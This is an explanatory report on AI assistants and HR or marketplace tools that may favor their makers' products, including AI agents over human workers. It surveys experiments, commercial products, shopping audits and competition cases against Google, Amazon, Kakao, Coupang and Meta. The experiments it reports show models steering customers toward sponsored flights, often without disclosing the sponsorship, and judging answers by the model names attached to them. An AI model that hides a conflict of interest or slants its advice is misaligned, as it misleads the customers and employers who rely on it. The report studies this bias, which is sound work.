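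The models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to customers whose requests suggested a well-paid occupation and 49% of the time to customers who seemed poorer. An HR assistant that behaved like this would promote its vendor's AI agent more to clients with bigger budgets.

The size of the commission had much less influence than the customer's wealth. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated part of the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly followed the instruction regardless of the commission, as long as the customer could pay, whereas in economic models of advice a larger margin produces more steering.

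Wu and colleagues also tested what models do when a customer has already chosen an unsponsored flight. Every model sometimes suggested a sponsored alternative. None gave false facts about the flights, but on average they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of these cases and left out the price in 21%. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended sponsored flights less often than most models and almost never described them more favorably, but when it did bring one up, it failed to disclose the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

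The rates depend on how researchers score the answers. Maier and colleagues tested ten newer models with publicly available weights and had three models, one of them from the same ten, classify the replies. The rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the classifier. Their first attempt gave 4.7% because the classifier hit its output limit before giving a verdict. The basic finding held in the replication, but rates from studies with different classifiers are not comparable.

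### Telling a model to be neutral

Telling the models to be fair did little to reduce their bias. Lehr and colleagues added an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased" in six of their twelve sets of ratings. The bias stayed the same in five and shrank slightly in the sixth. Overall, models given the instruction favored the option that matched their identity 64.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as without it.

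When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight over a cheaper one more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. Most other models recommended it less often, but many were still far from always choosing the cheaper flight.

Betley and colleagues compared a vague instruction with a specific one. They had two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, pick the best of four answers to each question from a file. One model wrote all the answers, and the researchers attached other models' names at random, so a fair judge would have picked each name 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked answers labeled Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and answers labeled GPT-4o 26% of the time. Codex favored the GPT-4o label on general questions but not on the proofs. Both agents also favored the names of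 more capable models.

On the general questions, telling the agents to load only the data suitable for a fair assessment removed the effect of the names for Claude Code but not for Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it for both. The second instruction worked because it kept the agents from seeing the names.

Specific instructions from the user also worked best in Maier and colleagues' flight experiment. When users asked for a neutral table of all flights and then the cheapest acceptable one, the rate of sponsored recommendations from the ten newer models fell from 47% to 1%. The table may have contributed little, since asking only for the cheapest acceptable flight reduced the rate to 2.4%. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser left it at 20%. A manager choosing between a worker and an AI agent would find it harder to write such a rule, because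 the cheapest acceptable option is often not the best one.

### Different causes need different tests

The three main experiments each vary one thing and keep the rest the same.

| Cause | What the researcher changes | What stays the same | Evidence of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity (Lehr and colleagues) | The name in the system prompt | Model, task and options | Ratings follow the name |
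| Training (Catal and colleagues) | The model, affiliated or control | Task and options | The affiliated model picks its vendor more often |
| Instruction (Wu and colleagues) | Which option has a sponsor | Model and wording of the instruction | Recommendations follow the sponsor |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Catal and colleagues sent their single-answer prompts through programming interfaces, where some models may be unable to identify themselves. If so, the estimates leave out any bias that a stated identity would add. Changing a model's stated name would not reveal a trained habit of using Amazon's services if the habit were the same under every name. A comparison with control models would miss any bias that the controls share, such as a preference for the best-known vendors.

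A researcher has to test the finished product to detect a vendor's own instructions. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,536 answers to shopping questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search. They used both the consumer apps and the programming interfaces for the two chatbots. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a request. They conclude that audits need to repeat queries under the conditions consumers face.

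The cause also affects who can fix the problem. The company deploying an assistant can delete a sponsorship instruction or change the assistant's name, but it usually can't retrain someone else's model. It can instead switch to another model or remove vendors' names from the information the model sees.

### No test of a worker against the maker's agent

None of these experiments had a model choose between a human worker and an AI agent that its maker sells. Catal and colleagues tested choices between software services, Wu and colleagues between flights, and Lehr and colleagues between two human job candidates who differed in which AI they had praised. The last result suggests a risk for applicants who criticize the model that screens them, but it doesn't show that the model would replace them with its maker's product.

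A model's bias toward its maker's products may not affect human workers. Every option in the test was a software service, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's extra choices of Google replaced choices of other vendors. In a staffing decision, a model might favor its maker's agent over a competitor's and still choose the human as often as a control model would. Or it might choose its maker's agent over a human it would have preferred to any other company's agent.

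An experiment could separate vendor bias from a general preference for AI labor by keeping the worker's and the agent's records the same and changing only the name of the agent's maker. Suppose a model chose the agent in 60% of cases when the model's maker sold it and in 50% when a competitor did, while control models chose it in 50% of cases under either name. The worker would then lose one job in ten to vendor bias. If the model chose the agent in 60% of cases under both names, the extra 10 points would instead suggest a general preference for AI labor.

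## AI evaluators and recommenders in commercial use

Several companies sell AI labor and also judge, rank or place human workers. Workday does this in HR software, Upwork and Fiverr in freelance work, and OpenAI and Microsoft in job search and recruiting. Some of these companies currently earn more when a client hires a person than an AI, but a change in pricing can reverse this incentive.

### Workday's records of employees and agents

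Workday sells employers software for managing their staff and finances. Its Agent System of Record adds AI agents to the same software, and Workday offers to manage them "just like you'd manage your people". The system shows each agent's owner, skills and users, and the value it delivers. According to Workday, it also shows leaders where work is moving from people to agents, so they can "refocus employees on the highest value work".

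When Workday announced its system for managing AI agents in early 2025, 311 Institute reported that the company would charge for its own agents but not for the system. If those terms still apply, Workday earns money whenever a customer uses one of its agents but nothing directly from measuring agents. In Hagiu and Jullien's model, that kind of pricing encourages steering. But Workday could also lose HR subscriptions if customers stop trusting its figures, which gives it a reason not to steer.

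Managers choose between a worker and an agent, relying on figures that Workday selects. Workday does not describe the system itself as making that choice. The system covers Workday's own agents and those of more than 65 partners and nearly 20 companies backed by Workday's venture fund. Workday therefore measures products that compete with its own and products it has invested in. A customer might use the same figures to decide how much work to leave to its employees.

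Those figures could mislead managers even if nobody at Workday intended it. A director at a health insurance company told Workday that the system's real value comes from logging every call an agent makes. Most employees' work leaves no comparable log. A manager might see 400 resolved requests beside an agent's name and only a job title beside a support worker's. But the logs would also record all the agent's failures, while some of the worker's mistakes would go unrecorded, so it is hard to predict which of them would look better.

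Workday's agents can also influence employees' careers. Techzine's *Workday tracks AI agent 'digital labour' in core systems of record* lists agents for recruiting, internal transfers and succession planning, and others for payroll, contracts and auditing. An employer could use one Workday agent to do payroll work and another to suggest which payroll employees to promote. When it announced the system, Workday promised secure access to data and openness to other companies' agents. It did not promise that its measures would treat employees and agents alike, or report any test of whether they do.

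### Upwork's fees and its assistant

Upwork is a marketplace where clients hire freelancers. Its AI assistant, Uma, writes job posts, interviews freelancers and reviews their proposals, according to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions. Upwork also offers AI-made shortlists to clients on its paid Business Plus plan. Uma therefore evaluates human workers, although the client makes the final choice.

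In 2025, Upwork also tried selling AI labor by letting clients have AI agents do work on the platform. Its chief executive, Hayden Brown, described the trials in *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026). She said the agents were "highly incapable" of finishing work alone, but that adding a freelancer raised completion rates by 70% or more. She gave no starting rate, so a 70% increase could mean a rise from 10% of jobs to 17%, or from 50% to 85%. Upwork ran these tests itself, and agents have since become much better at freelance projects, as the Remote Labor Index shows.

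Brown's conclusion that agents need people also suits Upwork's business. In the third quarter of 2026, Upwork (2026) reported revenue of $186 million on $914 million of client spending, or about 20 cents per dollar. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, and Upwork could instead sell the work of its own agent for $120, at a running cost of $40. At that average rate, Upwork would earn $100 from the freelancer and $80 from the agent. It would do better by recommending the freelancer even if the client would be happier with the agent. In general, Upwork would profit more from the agent only if

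agent's price − agent's running cost > 0.2 × freelancer's price

At a price of $180, the agent would earn Upwork $140 and the incentive would reverse. If an outside developer owned the agent and Upwork took the same 20%, Upwork would earn more from whichever option cost the client more. Upwork planned to offer freelancers and agents in pairs, which would give it a reason to recommend both when one would be enough.

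Uma creates a different conflict because it helps freelancers write proposals and helps clients review them. Eurofound reports that freelancers on the basic plan get a limited number of queries per week, while Freelancer Plus subscribers get unlimited use. If Uma favored proposals it had helped write, subscribers would have an advantage, and Upwork would sell more subscriptions even if it never intended the bias. The résumé experiments by Xu and colleagues make such a bias plausible, but they did not test Uma, and the models that draft proposals may differ from those that review them.

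### Agents that decide whether to hire a person

Upwork treats AI agents as customers in its newer products. Since August 2026, it has let outside agents such as Claude and ChatGPT search for freelancers and draft job posts. Spending on work that started through this connection grew by more than 150% from September to October, though Upwork did not give the amount.

An agent that can hire people must also decide when to hire them. That decision is closer to a direct choice between AI and human labor than anything in Upwork's own recommendations. Suppose a client asks an agent for a marketing video, and the agent can make it or hire an editor. If the agent's maker charges by use, the maker earns more when the agent does the work. The agent might also overrate its own ability. Upwork would learn of the task only if the agent looked for a person, so its records could not show how often agents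 should have hired someone and didn't.

In March 2026, Brown said that agents were coming to Upwork for tasks they often could not do themselves, but that they were not good at hiring because they did not clearly understand the work. An agent that does not clearly understand a task might also misjudge whether it needs help.

### Fiverr's models of individual freelancers

Fiverr, a competing marketplace, lets freelancers train an AI model on their own past work, set its price and keep ownership of what they create. Fiverr says its search agent, Neo, recommends freelancers to clients. If Neo sent a client to an illustrator's model instead of to the illustrator, she would still be paid, though perhaps less than for doing the work herself, while an illustrator without a model would earn nothing from that client. Favoritism toward AI on Fiverr could therefore move income from some freelancers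 to others, as well as from people to AI companies.

### OpenAI's agents and its plans for job matching

OpenAI sells AI labor directly to employers. In September 2026, its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) announced agents "that can take on ongoing responsibilities", which sounds more like a job than a single task. The next month, after a pilot with 1,000 employees, Uber began giving more than 30,000 employees access to ChatGPT Work, an agent that OpenAI says can "deliver finished work".

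The Decoder's *OpenAI turns ChatGPT into a career platform* reports that ChatGPT now shows users in the United States job listings and freelance work from Indeed, Upwork and other sources. ChatGPT selects listings to match the user's experience and goals, and users apply on the original sites. The user is choosing between jobs, so OpenAI's agents are not competing for the recommendation.

ChatGPT's résumé tool creates a less direct conflict of interest. If employers screen applicants with an OpenAI model that favors résumés written by OpenAI's models, applicants have a reason to use ChatGPT. OpenAI would then benefit from both employers' and applicants' use of its models, even though the employers run the screening and might not know about the bias.

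A larger conflict could arise from a service that OpenAI announced but does not appear to have launched. In *Expanding economic opportunity with AI*, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo (2025), described a jobs platform that would use AI to match workers with companies. It would serve businesses that want to hire someone and those that "just need help with a specific task". Fortune (2025) reported that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, the platform could be ready by mid-2026. OpenAI now sells ChatGPT Work to businesses that need help with tasks, so a fair matching service would sometimes have to recommend a person over OpenAI's own product. Simo did not say who would pay for the platform or whether it would ever suggest AI instead of a worker.

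The plan also includes certificates in using AI, which workers would prepare for in ChatGPT. OpenAI aims to certify 10 million Americans by 2030. Simo told Bloomberg, in remarks quoted by Built In, that candidates could prove their skills with a certificate and OpenAI would match them with employers. A worker who had learned to use a competitor's tools might look less qualified than an equally capable worker with OpenAI's certificate. That would be vendor bias, but it would favor another person rather than an AI agent.

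A manager can ask ChatGPT directly whether to hire an analyst or give the work to ChatGPT. OpenAI's financial interest in the answer depends on how it charges the employer. If the employer pays by use, OpenAI earns money from each task ChatGPT does. If the employer pays a fixed price for each employee with access, extra tasks add computing costs but no revenue, while a new analyst with a ChatGPT account brings in another fee. An employer would therefore need to check its own contract to judge the conflict of interest.

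OpenAI and Upwork now also study the labor market together. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published in November 2026, reports that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. These findings suit both companies, because OpenAI sells the tools and Upwork supplies people who know how to use them. They may well be correct, but checking them independently would require similar data on what clients ask ChatGPT to do and what they pay freelancers to do.

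### Microsoft and LinkedIn

Microsoft sells AI agents to employers, owns LinkedIn and has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. LinkedIn offers recruiters an AI assistant that finds and screens candidates. Microsoft could profit if that assistant persuaded an employer to use an agent instead of hiring, but LinkedIn would lose recruiting revenue. Employers also usually start using the assistant after they have decided to hire. The conflict of interest is probably more serious in Copilot, Microsoft's general workplace assistant, because a manager might consult it before deciding whether to advertise a job.

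### How widely employers use these products

The companies' adoption figures are little help in estimating how often AI judges workers. Workday has more than 11,000 customers but does not report how many use its system for managing agents. In its announcement, it says in one place that 82% of organizations are expanding their use of AI agents and in another that 82% already use them. It refers readers to a report based on nearly 3,000 business leaders. The two claims differ, because a company can use agents without expanding their use, and neither is about hiring or performance reviews.

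Business Plus, the Upwork plan with AI-made shortlists, accounted for 8% of client spending in the third quarter of 2026, or about $73 million. At most that much spending was based on the plan's shortlists, since clients can ignore them. The figure excludes clients on other plans who use Uma, Upwork's AI assistant, to review proposals.

### Audits of shopping advice

No published study appears to have measured whether Workday's agent system, Upwork's Uma, Fiverr's Neo, LinkedIn's hiring assistant or ChatGPT favors AI over people when advising an employer. Auditors have studied shopping advice more closely, because there they can test the consumer apps directly.

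In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put 117 questions about physical products to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search. They took the questions from real conversations with chatbots and asked each one three times, without logging in, through internet connections in the Netherlands. For Google Search, they recorded the AI Overviews, the AI-written answers shown above some search results. The table covers answers that recommended at least one product or brand.

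| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Calls a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Asks the user a clarifying question | 82% | 94% | 97% |
| Overlap in products when asked again | 18% | 29% | 42% |

The overlap is the number of products that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either. If each answer names five products, an overlap of 18% means they share one or two, and 42% means they share about three. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted different names for the same phone as different products.

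ChatGPT gave the most confident but least consistent advice. Its answers to the same question differed from each other about as much as they differed from Google's. A manager who asked it whether to use an AI agent or a human worker might likewise get a firm answer that would change on a second try. A single bad recommendation is therefore weak evidence of bias, since it could result from inconsistency.

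### Google's use of YouTube

The audit did not test whether the apps favor their makers' products, but its data on sources include one possible sign of this. YouTube, which Google owns, appeared in 30% of the AI Overviews that showed any sources, though Reddit, which Google does not own, appeared in 35%. Google may just be drawing on sites where people discuss and review products. Google's Gemini app showed YouTube in only 7% of its answers with sources, so a company-wide policy of promoting YouTube is an unlikely explanation.

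For the same questions, Gemini's programming interface was 44 percentage points more likely than its app to show YouTube and 29 points more likely to show Reddit. An auditor who used only the programming interface would have greatly overestimated how often Gemini sends its users to YouTube, which Google owns. ChatGPT's programming interface showed more manufacturers' websites, such as Nvidia's, while its app showed more technology magazines. The researchers do not attribute these gaps to the method of access alone, because the model versions may also have differed.

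Even a complete list of the sources a system displays leaves out most of what it finds. ChatGPT's API retrieved an average of 37 pages per question and cited about three. If a system favored certain companies when choosing among those 37 pages, users would see only the pages it cited. Similarly, if an HR assistant looked up ten AI agents and mentioned two, an employer would not see the other eight.

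### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI also has a growing reason to influence shopping advice. In August 2026, it extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 more European markets. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite research in which ads appeared most often alongside requests for product recommendations, in 10% to 14% of sessions. They did not test whether advertisers' products received better recommendations. A separate advertisement need not affect the answer next to it, but in experiments with sponsored flights, models often promoted a sponsor when their instructions encouraged it.

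The researchers' full collection contains 2,528 requests for commercial advice, including questions about software and services. An auditor could use them to compare how often ChatGPT and Gemini recommend their makers' products. Testing whether the chatbots favor AI labor over human labor would require new questions that include hiring a person as an option.

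## Competition cases on companies that favored their own services

Outside researchers can rarely examine how a company's products work internally, but competition authorities can demand its internal documents and traffic records. Their cases against Google, Amazon, Kakao Mobility, Coupang and Meta are therefore some of the best-documented examples of companies that ranked or selected others' services while selling their own. None involved a choice between a human worker and an AI agent. The Korean case on Kakao Mobility's taxi dispatch is the most similar to an AI system assigning work, and the Korean case on Coupang's rankings and reviews is the most similar to a biased evaluation.

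EU competition law forbids dominant companies from abusing their position by harming "competition on the merits", meaning competition through better prices, quality, choice or innovation. It has no general ban on companies favoring their own products. To prove abuse, an authority must show that the company is dominant, that its conduct went beyond competition on the merits, and that the conduct could restrict competition. An HR vendor with a small market share would not break this rule even if its assistant unfairly recommended the vendor's own AI agent. Korean law also forbids all companies, dominant or not, from attracting customers by deception.

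### How Google ranked shopping services

Google's comparison shopping service shows offers from online stores but does not sell anything itself. It launched in Europe in 2004 as Froogle and did poorly against established competitors. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), which announced a €2.42 billion fine against the company, quotes an internal Google document from 2006: "Froogle simply doesn't work". From 2008, Google promoted the service through its search engine, which handled more than 90% of searches in most European countries.

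Google ranked its own shopping service and competing services by different procedures. Its own results appeared in a box at or near the top of the page, with pictures. Competing services could appear only as plain blue links, and Google's general ranking algorithms, such as Panda, could move those links down. Google's own service was exempt from these algorithms. On average, even the highest-ranked competitor appeared on the fourth page of results.

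The Commission objected that Google did not apply the same criteria for position and display to its own service as to competing ones. It did not object to the boxes or the ranking criteria as such.

### The traffic evidence against Google

The Commission analyzed internal documents, financial and traffic data, experiments on how people use search results, and about 1.7 billion search queries. It also sent questionnaires to several hundred companies. The ten results on the first page got about 95% of all clicks on general search results, and the top result got about 35%. The first result on page two got about 1%.

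A search engine tries to put the most relevant results first, so these figures do not prove that position causes clicks. The Commission therefore also relied on evidence that moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half. The result was equally relevant in both places, so the change in position must have caused the drop.

After Google began promoting its shopping service, traffic to the service increased 45-fold in the United Kingdom, 35-fold in Germany and 14-fold in Italy. This growth alone is weak evidence, because a service that starts with few visitors can grow quickly when it improves. The stronger evidence is that traffic to certain competitors suddenly fell after Google demoted them, by 85% in the United Kingdom, 80% in France and up to 92% in Germany. The Commission found that other factors could not explain these drops. Some competitors later recovered part of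 their traffic, but none recovered all of it.

### Why the court did not ban self-preferencing

Google challenged the decision in the EU's General Court, which upheld most of it in 2021, and then in the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024) dismissed the appeal, which made the fine final. But it also states that a dominant company does not necessarily depart from competition on the merits when it treats its own products better than its competitors'. The circumstances matter, and in Google's case there were three:

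- Comparison shopping services depended on visitors from Google. More visitors made a service more useful and attracted more stores, so losing them could start a decline that ended with the service closing.
- Users concentrated on the first three to five results and tended to assume that the most visible ones were the most relevant.
- Visitors from Google made up a large share of competitors' traffic, and competitors could not effectively replace them through advertising, apps or other websites.

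By this reasoning, a dominant HR vendor would face more legal risk if makers of AI agents got most of their customers through the vendor's assistant, managers rarely looked past the first recommendation, and the makers had no other good way to reach employers.

The court also had to decide whether Google had discriminated or had just preferred better results. It agreed with the General Court that Google treated results differently based on their source rather than their content. *The General Court largely dismisses Google's action* (General Court of the European Union, 2021) explains that competitors' results could never get the same position or display as Google's, even if they were more relevant. A box open to whichever service had the best results would have been much easier to defend, even if Google's own service usually filled it.

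### Google's quality defense

Google argued that it had introduced the boxes and ranking algorithms to improve its search engine. The General Court accepted that these features might be improvements, but found that this did not justify applying them unequally. It also found that Google had not shown efficiency gains that would outweigh the harm to competition.

Google also argued that it could not display other companies' results with the same quality and reliability as its own. The General Court rejected this argument, and the Court of Justice would not reconsider it because appeals to that court cover only questions of law. An HR vendor could face a similar dispute if its assistant showed detailed performance figures only for the vendor's own agent. The vendor could truthfully say that the figures help managers, but it would still have to explain why competing agents could not supply the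 same figures.

For its most technical defense, Google relied on two studies of what would have happened without the boxes. One was an ablation experiment, which removes part of a system to see what changes. The other was a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how two groups change over time when only one is affected. According to Google, both showed that removing the boxes made no material difference to competitors' traffic, so the boxes could not have caused the losses.

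The courts found the studies insufficient because they left the demotions in place. The boxes alone might make little difference, judging by the Commission's click figures. If the first result on page two gets about 1% of clicks, a competitor on page four will get almost none, with or without a box on page one. Google pointed out that each practice was lawful by itself, but the Court of Justice held that the comparison had to remove both the boxes and the demotions, because their combined effect had redirected the traffic. If an HR assistant highlighted its vendor's agent and also hid unfavorable facts about it, an audit that removed only the highlighting could make the same mistake, because the recommendations might not change.

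Google also argued that the Commission should have applied the strict test for cases in which a dominant company refuses to share something its competitors cannot do without. The courts held that this test did not apply, because Google had given competitors access to its results pages but treated them worse there. The Commission also did not have to prove that Google's conduct could exclude a competitor as efficient as Google. The Court of Justice agreed that nobody could have measured competitors' efficiency reliably under the conditions in that market.

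The General Court sided with Google on one point and annulled, for lack of proof, the Commission's finding of potential harm to competition between general search engines. The fine stayed the same because the Commission had not included sales in that market when calculating it.

### Amazon's featured offer

Amazon sells its own goods alongside those of independent sellers, and stores and delivers goods for many of those sellers. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon selects one as the featured offer, which shoppers can buy with the main purchase button. Only one seller can be the featured offer, whereas Google's competitors still appeared in its list of results. In this respect, Amazon's system is more like an assistant that recommends one worker or agent for a task than Google's is.

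Italy's competition authority fined Amazon €1.13 billion in December 2021. It found that Amazon was dominant in marketplace services in Italy and gave advantages to sellers who paid for its storage and delivery service. These included the Prime label, access to sales events such as Black Friday, and a better chance of becoming the featured offer. The authority concluded that this harmed competing delivery companies, as well as competing marketplaces, because sellers who kept their stock in Amazon's warehouses were less likely to sell elsewhere. Amazon rejected the finding and argued that small businesses had many ways to sell online and offline. After a ruling by an administrative court in Rome, the authority reduced the fine to about €752 million.

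The favored sellers in this case were independent companies that bought another Amazon service. An HR vendor that does not make AI agents could create the same kind of bias by favoring agents whose makers pay to run them on the vendor's cloud servers.

The European Commission investigated similar conduct in other EU countries. It took the preliminary view that Amazon's rules for the featured offer and Prime favored its own retail business and sellers who used its delivery service. In December 2022, Amazon settled the case with legally binding commitments. It promised to apply the same criteria to all sellers when choosing the featured offer, to display a second offer if it differed enough from the first in price or delivery, and to let Prime sellers choose their own delivery companies. The commitments last five or seven years, so all are still in force in December 2026. The Commission did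 not find that Amazon had broken the law, and no court has ruled on whether Amazon's criteria were fair.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, accusing it of illegally maintaining a monopoly. They allege that Amazon makes it hard for shoppers to find sellers who offer lower prices on other websites, and effectively requires sellers to use its delivery service to qualify for Prime. They also allege that Amazon's search results favor its own products over ones that Amazon knows are better. If the FTC proves this last claim from Amazon's own records, it will not need to supply its own measure of quality. Amazon says that its practices have led to lower prices, faster delivery and more choice. The court has scheduled a trial for February 2027.

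### How Kakao Mobility assigned taxi rides

Kakao Mobility runs Kakao T, an app that matches passengers with taxi drivers. In 2019, it launched a taxi franchise, Kakao T Blue. The company therefore assigns work to drivers in its own franchise and to drivers outside it. Chambers and Partners' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025), a legal guide, puts Kakao Mobility's share of the taxi-app market at about 90% and its share of the franchised taxi market at about 74%.

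In February 2023, the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) found that Kakao Mobility's dispatch algorithm gave priority to affiliated taxis and sent less profitable trips of under one kilometer to unaffiliated ones. The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Mobility's 'Secret Preferential Treatment'* reports that, according to the KFTC, the company secretly used this algorithm to increase the number of its affiliated taxis. The KFTC argued that Kakao had used its dominance in ordinary taxi calls to gain power in the franchise market, which then further reduced competition in ordinary calls. It ordered Kakao to change its conduct and fined it 27.1 billion won (about $20 million).

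The KFTC and Kakao disagreed mainly about the use of drivers' acceptance rates, the share of offered calls that a driver accepts. The Asia Business Daily reports that the KFTC considered the algorithm discriminatory because its design inevitably gave affiliated drivers more calls. Kakao replied that it used acceptance rates to find passengers a taxi faster and to stop drivers from picking only the calls they liked, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Mobility "Regret Fair Trade Commission's 'Call Steering' Judgment"*. The company also denied that changing the algorithm without announcing it showed any particular intent, since the algorithm was a trade secret.

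A simple calculation shows how far this argument could justify favoring affiliated drivers. Suppose the app offers a call to one driver at a time, and each refusal costs the passenger 10 seconds. If drivers accept a share p of the calls, the average delay from refusals is

10 × (1/p − 1) seconds

If affiliated drivers accept 80% of calls, with an average delay of 2.5 seconds, and unaffiliated drivers accept 20%, with an average delay of 40 seconds, then offering the call to affiliated drivers saves the passenger time if they are less than about 38 seconds farther away. If the algorithm prefers affiliated drivers who are five minutes farther away, faster matching cannot be the whole explanation. These numbers are invented, but an authority could make the same calculation with real ones from the dispatch records.

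### Why the court annulled Kakao's penalty

On May 22, 2025, the Seoul High Court canceled both the fine and the order, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Seoul High Court Cancels 27.1 Billion Won Fine Against Kakao Mobility*. Chambers and Partners reports that the court found it difficult to conclude that Kakao had discriminated between affiliated and unaffiliated drivers. The KFTC's case depended on showing discrimination, because Kakao's large market share alone did not make its dispatch system illegal.

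Google's competitors could never appear in its shopping box, however good their results were, but an unaffiliated driver could in principle get more calls by accepting more of them. A rule based on acceptance rates is therefore easier to defend than one that favors the company's own service by name.

Such a rule can still favor affiliates in practice. If franchised drivers have to accept almost every call and other drivers can refuse freely, acceptance rates will largely show who belongs to the franchise. Whether this is unfair depends on how much passengers benefit and whether the app calculates the rate in the same way for both groups.

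A system that assigned work by acceptance rate would also send most of it to AI agents, which can accept every task. Kakao's defense would be less convincing for such a system if the client cared more about the quality of the work than about how soon it started.

The KFTC appealed Kakao's victory on dispatch to the Supreme Court of Korea, Lee (2025) reported that June in *Kakao Mobility faces South Korea Supreme Court appeal over self-preferencing ruling*. That victory could still be reversed, because the appeal was pending in late November 2026, according to *과징금 취소돼도 남는 청구서* (조, 2026) in the Korean newspaper eToday. A separate penalty, for blocking calls to taxis in competing franchises, is before the Seoul High Court.

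### Coupang's rankings and employee reviews

Coupang, a large Korean online retailer, sells its own-brand products and goods it buys from suppliers, and hosts independent sellers. Kwon, Seok and Yeom report in *Coupang fined 140 billion won for manipulating search results for private brands* that the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) announced a fine of 140 billion won in June 2024 and decided to refer the company to prosecutors. The final fine was 162.8 billion won because the KFTC added about 11 months of sales to the calculation.

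The Asia Business Daily's *Fair Trade Commission Delivers Decision Document to Coupang* reports that the KFTC found Coupang had manipulated its search algorithm to raise products it owned in the "Coupang Ranking". The KFTC dated the conduct from February 2019. The same newspaper's *Coupang Readily Pays 162.8 Billion Won in Penalties* reports that the KFTC also found Coupang had used about 2,000 employees to post around 70,000 reviews of its own-brand products.

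Adjusting the ranking biases the result after the products have been compared, while employee reviews bias the information used to compare them. If reviews affected a product's position, even an algorithm that treated all products alike would favor those Coupang's employees had praised. Likewise, an unbiased model would not correct a performance summary that an HR vendor had written for its own AI agent.

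The KFTC accused Coupang of deceiving customers, so the main question is what shoppers believed about the rankings and reviews. A supermarket can put its own brand at eye level without misleading anyone, because shoppers do not take shelf position as a judgment of quality. They may well expect an online ranking to reflect quality or popularity, and reviews to come from ordinary buyers. A deception charge could also apply to a non-dominant company's AI assistant, if the company presented a paid or self-interested recommendation as neutral advice.

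Coupang denies that it misled anyone. It argues that shoppers sensibly choose its Rocket Delivery service for its low prices and convenience (*'140 Billion Won Fine' Coupang Says "Fair Trade Commission's Measures Are Outdated"*, The Asia Business Daily). In 2025, it told the Seoul High Court that its rankings followed consumers' preferences (Lee, 2025, *Coupang defends search rankings, rejects KFTC claims of unfair inducement*).

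Consumer preferences could be a good defense for the rankings if shoppers value fast delivery and Coupang's own stock arrives sooner. But Coupang could then rank all products by delivery time, giving the same credit to an independent seller who delivered equally fast. Raising a product because Coupang owns it would require a different justification. Consumer preferences also do not explain why employees should write the reviews.

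At a hearing in June 2026, Coupang and the KFTC disagreed about whether rankings should reflect the platform's business judgment or a product's objective quality. Lee (2026), in *Coupang, KFTC clash over ranking algorithms in latest appeal hearing*, reports that both also cited a Supreme Court ruling on the shopping search of Naver, a Korean internet company, but interpreted it differently. The court hearing Coupang's case had not decided it by then. It had suspended the KFTC's order during the lawsuit but not the fine, which Coupang paid and will recover if it wins. The suspension is therefore weak evidence of who will win.

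### Meta's AI assistant in WhatsApp

The case against Meta is about access to users, not ranking. In October 2025, Meta changed the terms of the interface businesses use to connect to WhatsApp. The new terms excluded other companies' general-purpose AI assistants, leaving Meta AI as the only one available, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*.

Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp. In December 2025, it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy while the investigation continued. The European Commission opened a case the same month, which at first excluded Italy. In February 2026, *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026) set out the Commission's preliminary view that Meta had broken EU law and risked blocking competitors from a fast-growing market.

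Meta argued that AI chatbots strained a system designed for other purposes, and that their makers could reach users through app stores and their own websites. In March 2026, it let competing assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026) reports that the Commission found in April that the fee was, at first sight, equivalent in practice to the earlier ban. The Commission also extended its case to Italy.

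On June 9, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) gives two grounds for the order: Meta's conduct appeared at first sight to break competition law, and it threatened serious and irreparable harm before the investigation could finish. Interim measures require less proof than a final decision. The Google investigation took almost seven years from its opening to the Commission's decision, which shows why an authority might not want to wait.

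Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) notes that the Commission has seldom used this power. Meta had five working days to comply and said it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *The EU just ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back*. The June order is provisional, so it does not establish that Meta broke the law. The main investigation has no deadline and could lead to a fine of up to 10% of Meta's worldwide revenue.

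The dispute over the fee matters for HR software that admits AI agents from other companies. A vendor could list every agent and rank them all fairly, but charge competitors so much to connect that few could afford it. Managers would then see a fair ranking of only a few agents.

### The evidence and defenses that mattered

The cases are at different stages, and only the one against Google has reached a final judgment from a supreme court.

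| Case | Main evidence or issue | Company's main defense | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | Separate ranking rules for Google's service, and competitors' loss of traffic | The features improved search | Rejected; fine final |
| Amazon, Italy | Advantages tied to use of Amazon's delivery service | Sellers have many alternatives | Authority rejected it; fine later reduced |
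| Amazon, EU | Featured-offer and Prime rules | None tested in court | Binding commitments; no finding of illegality |
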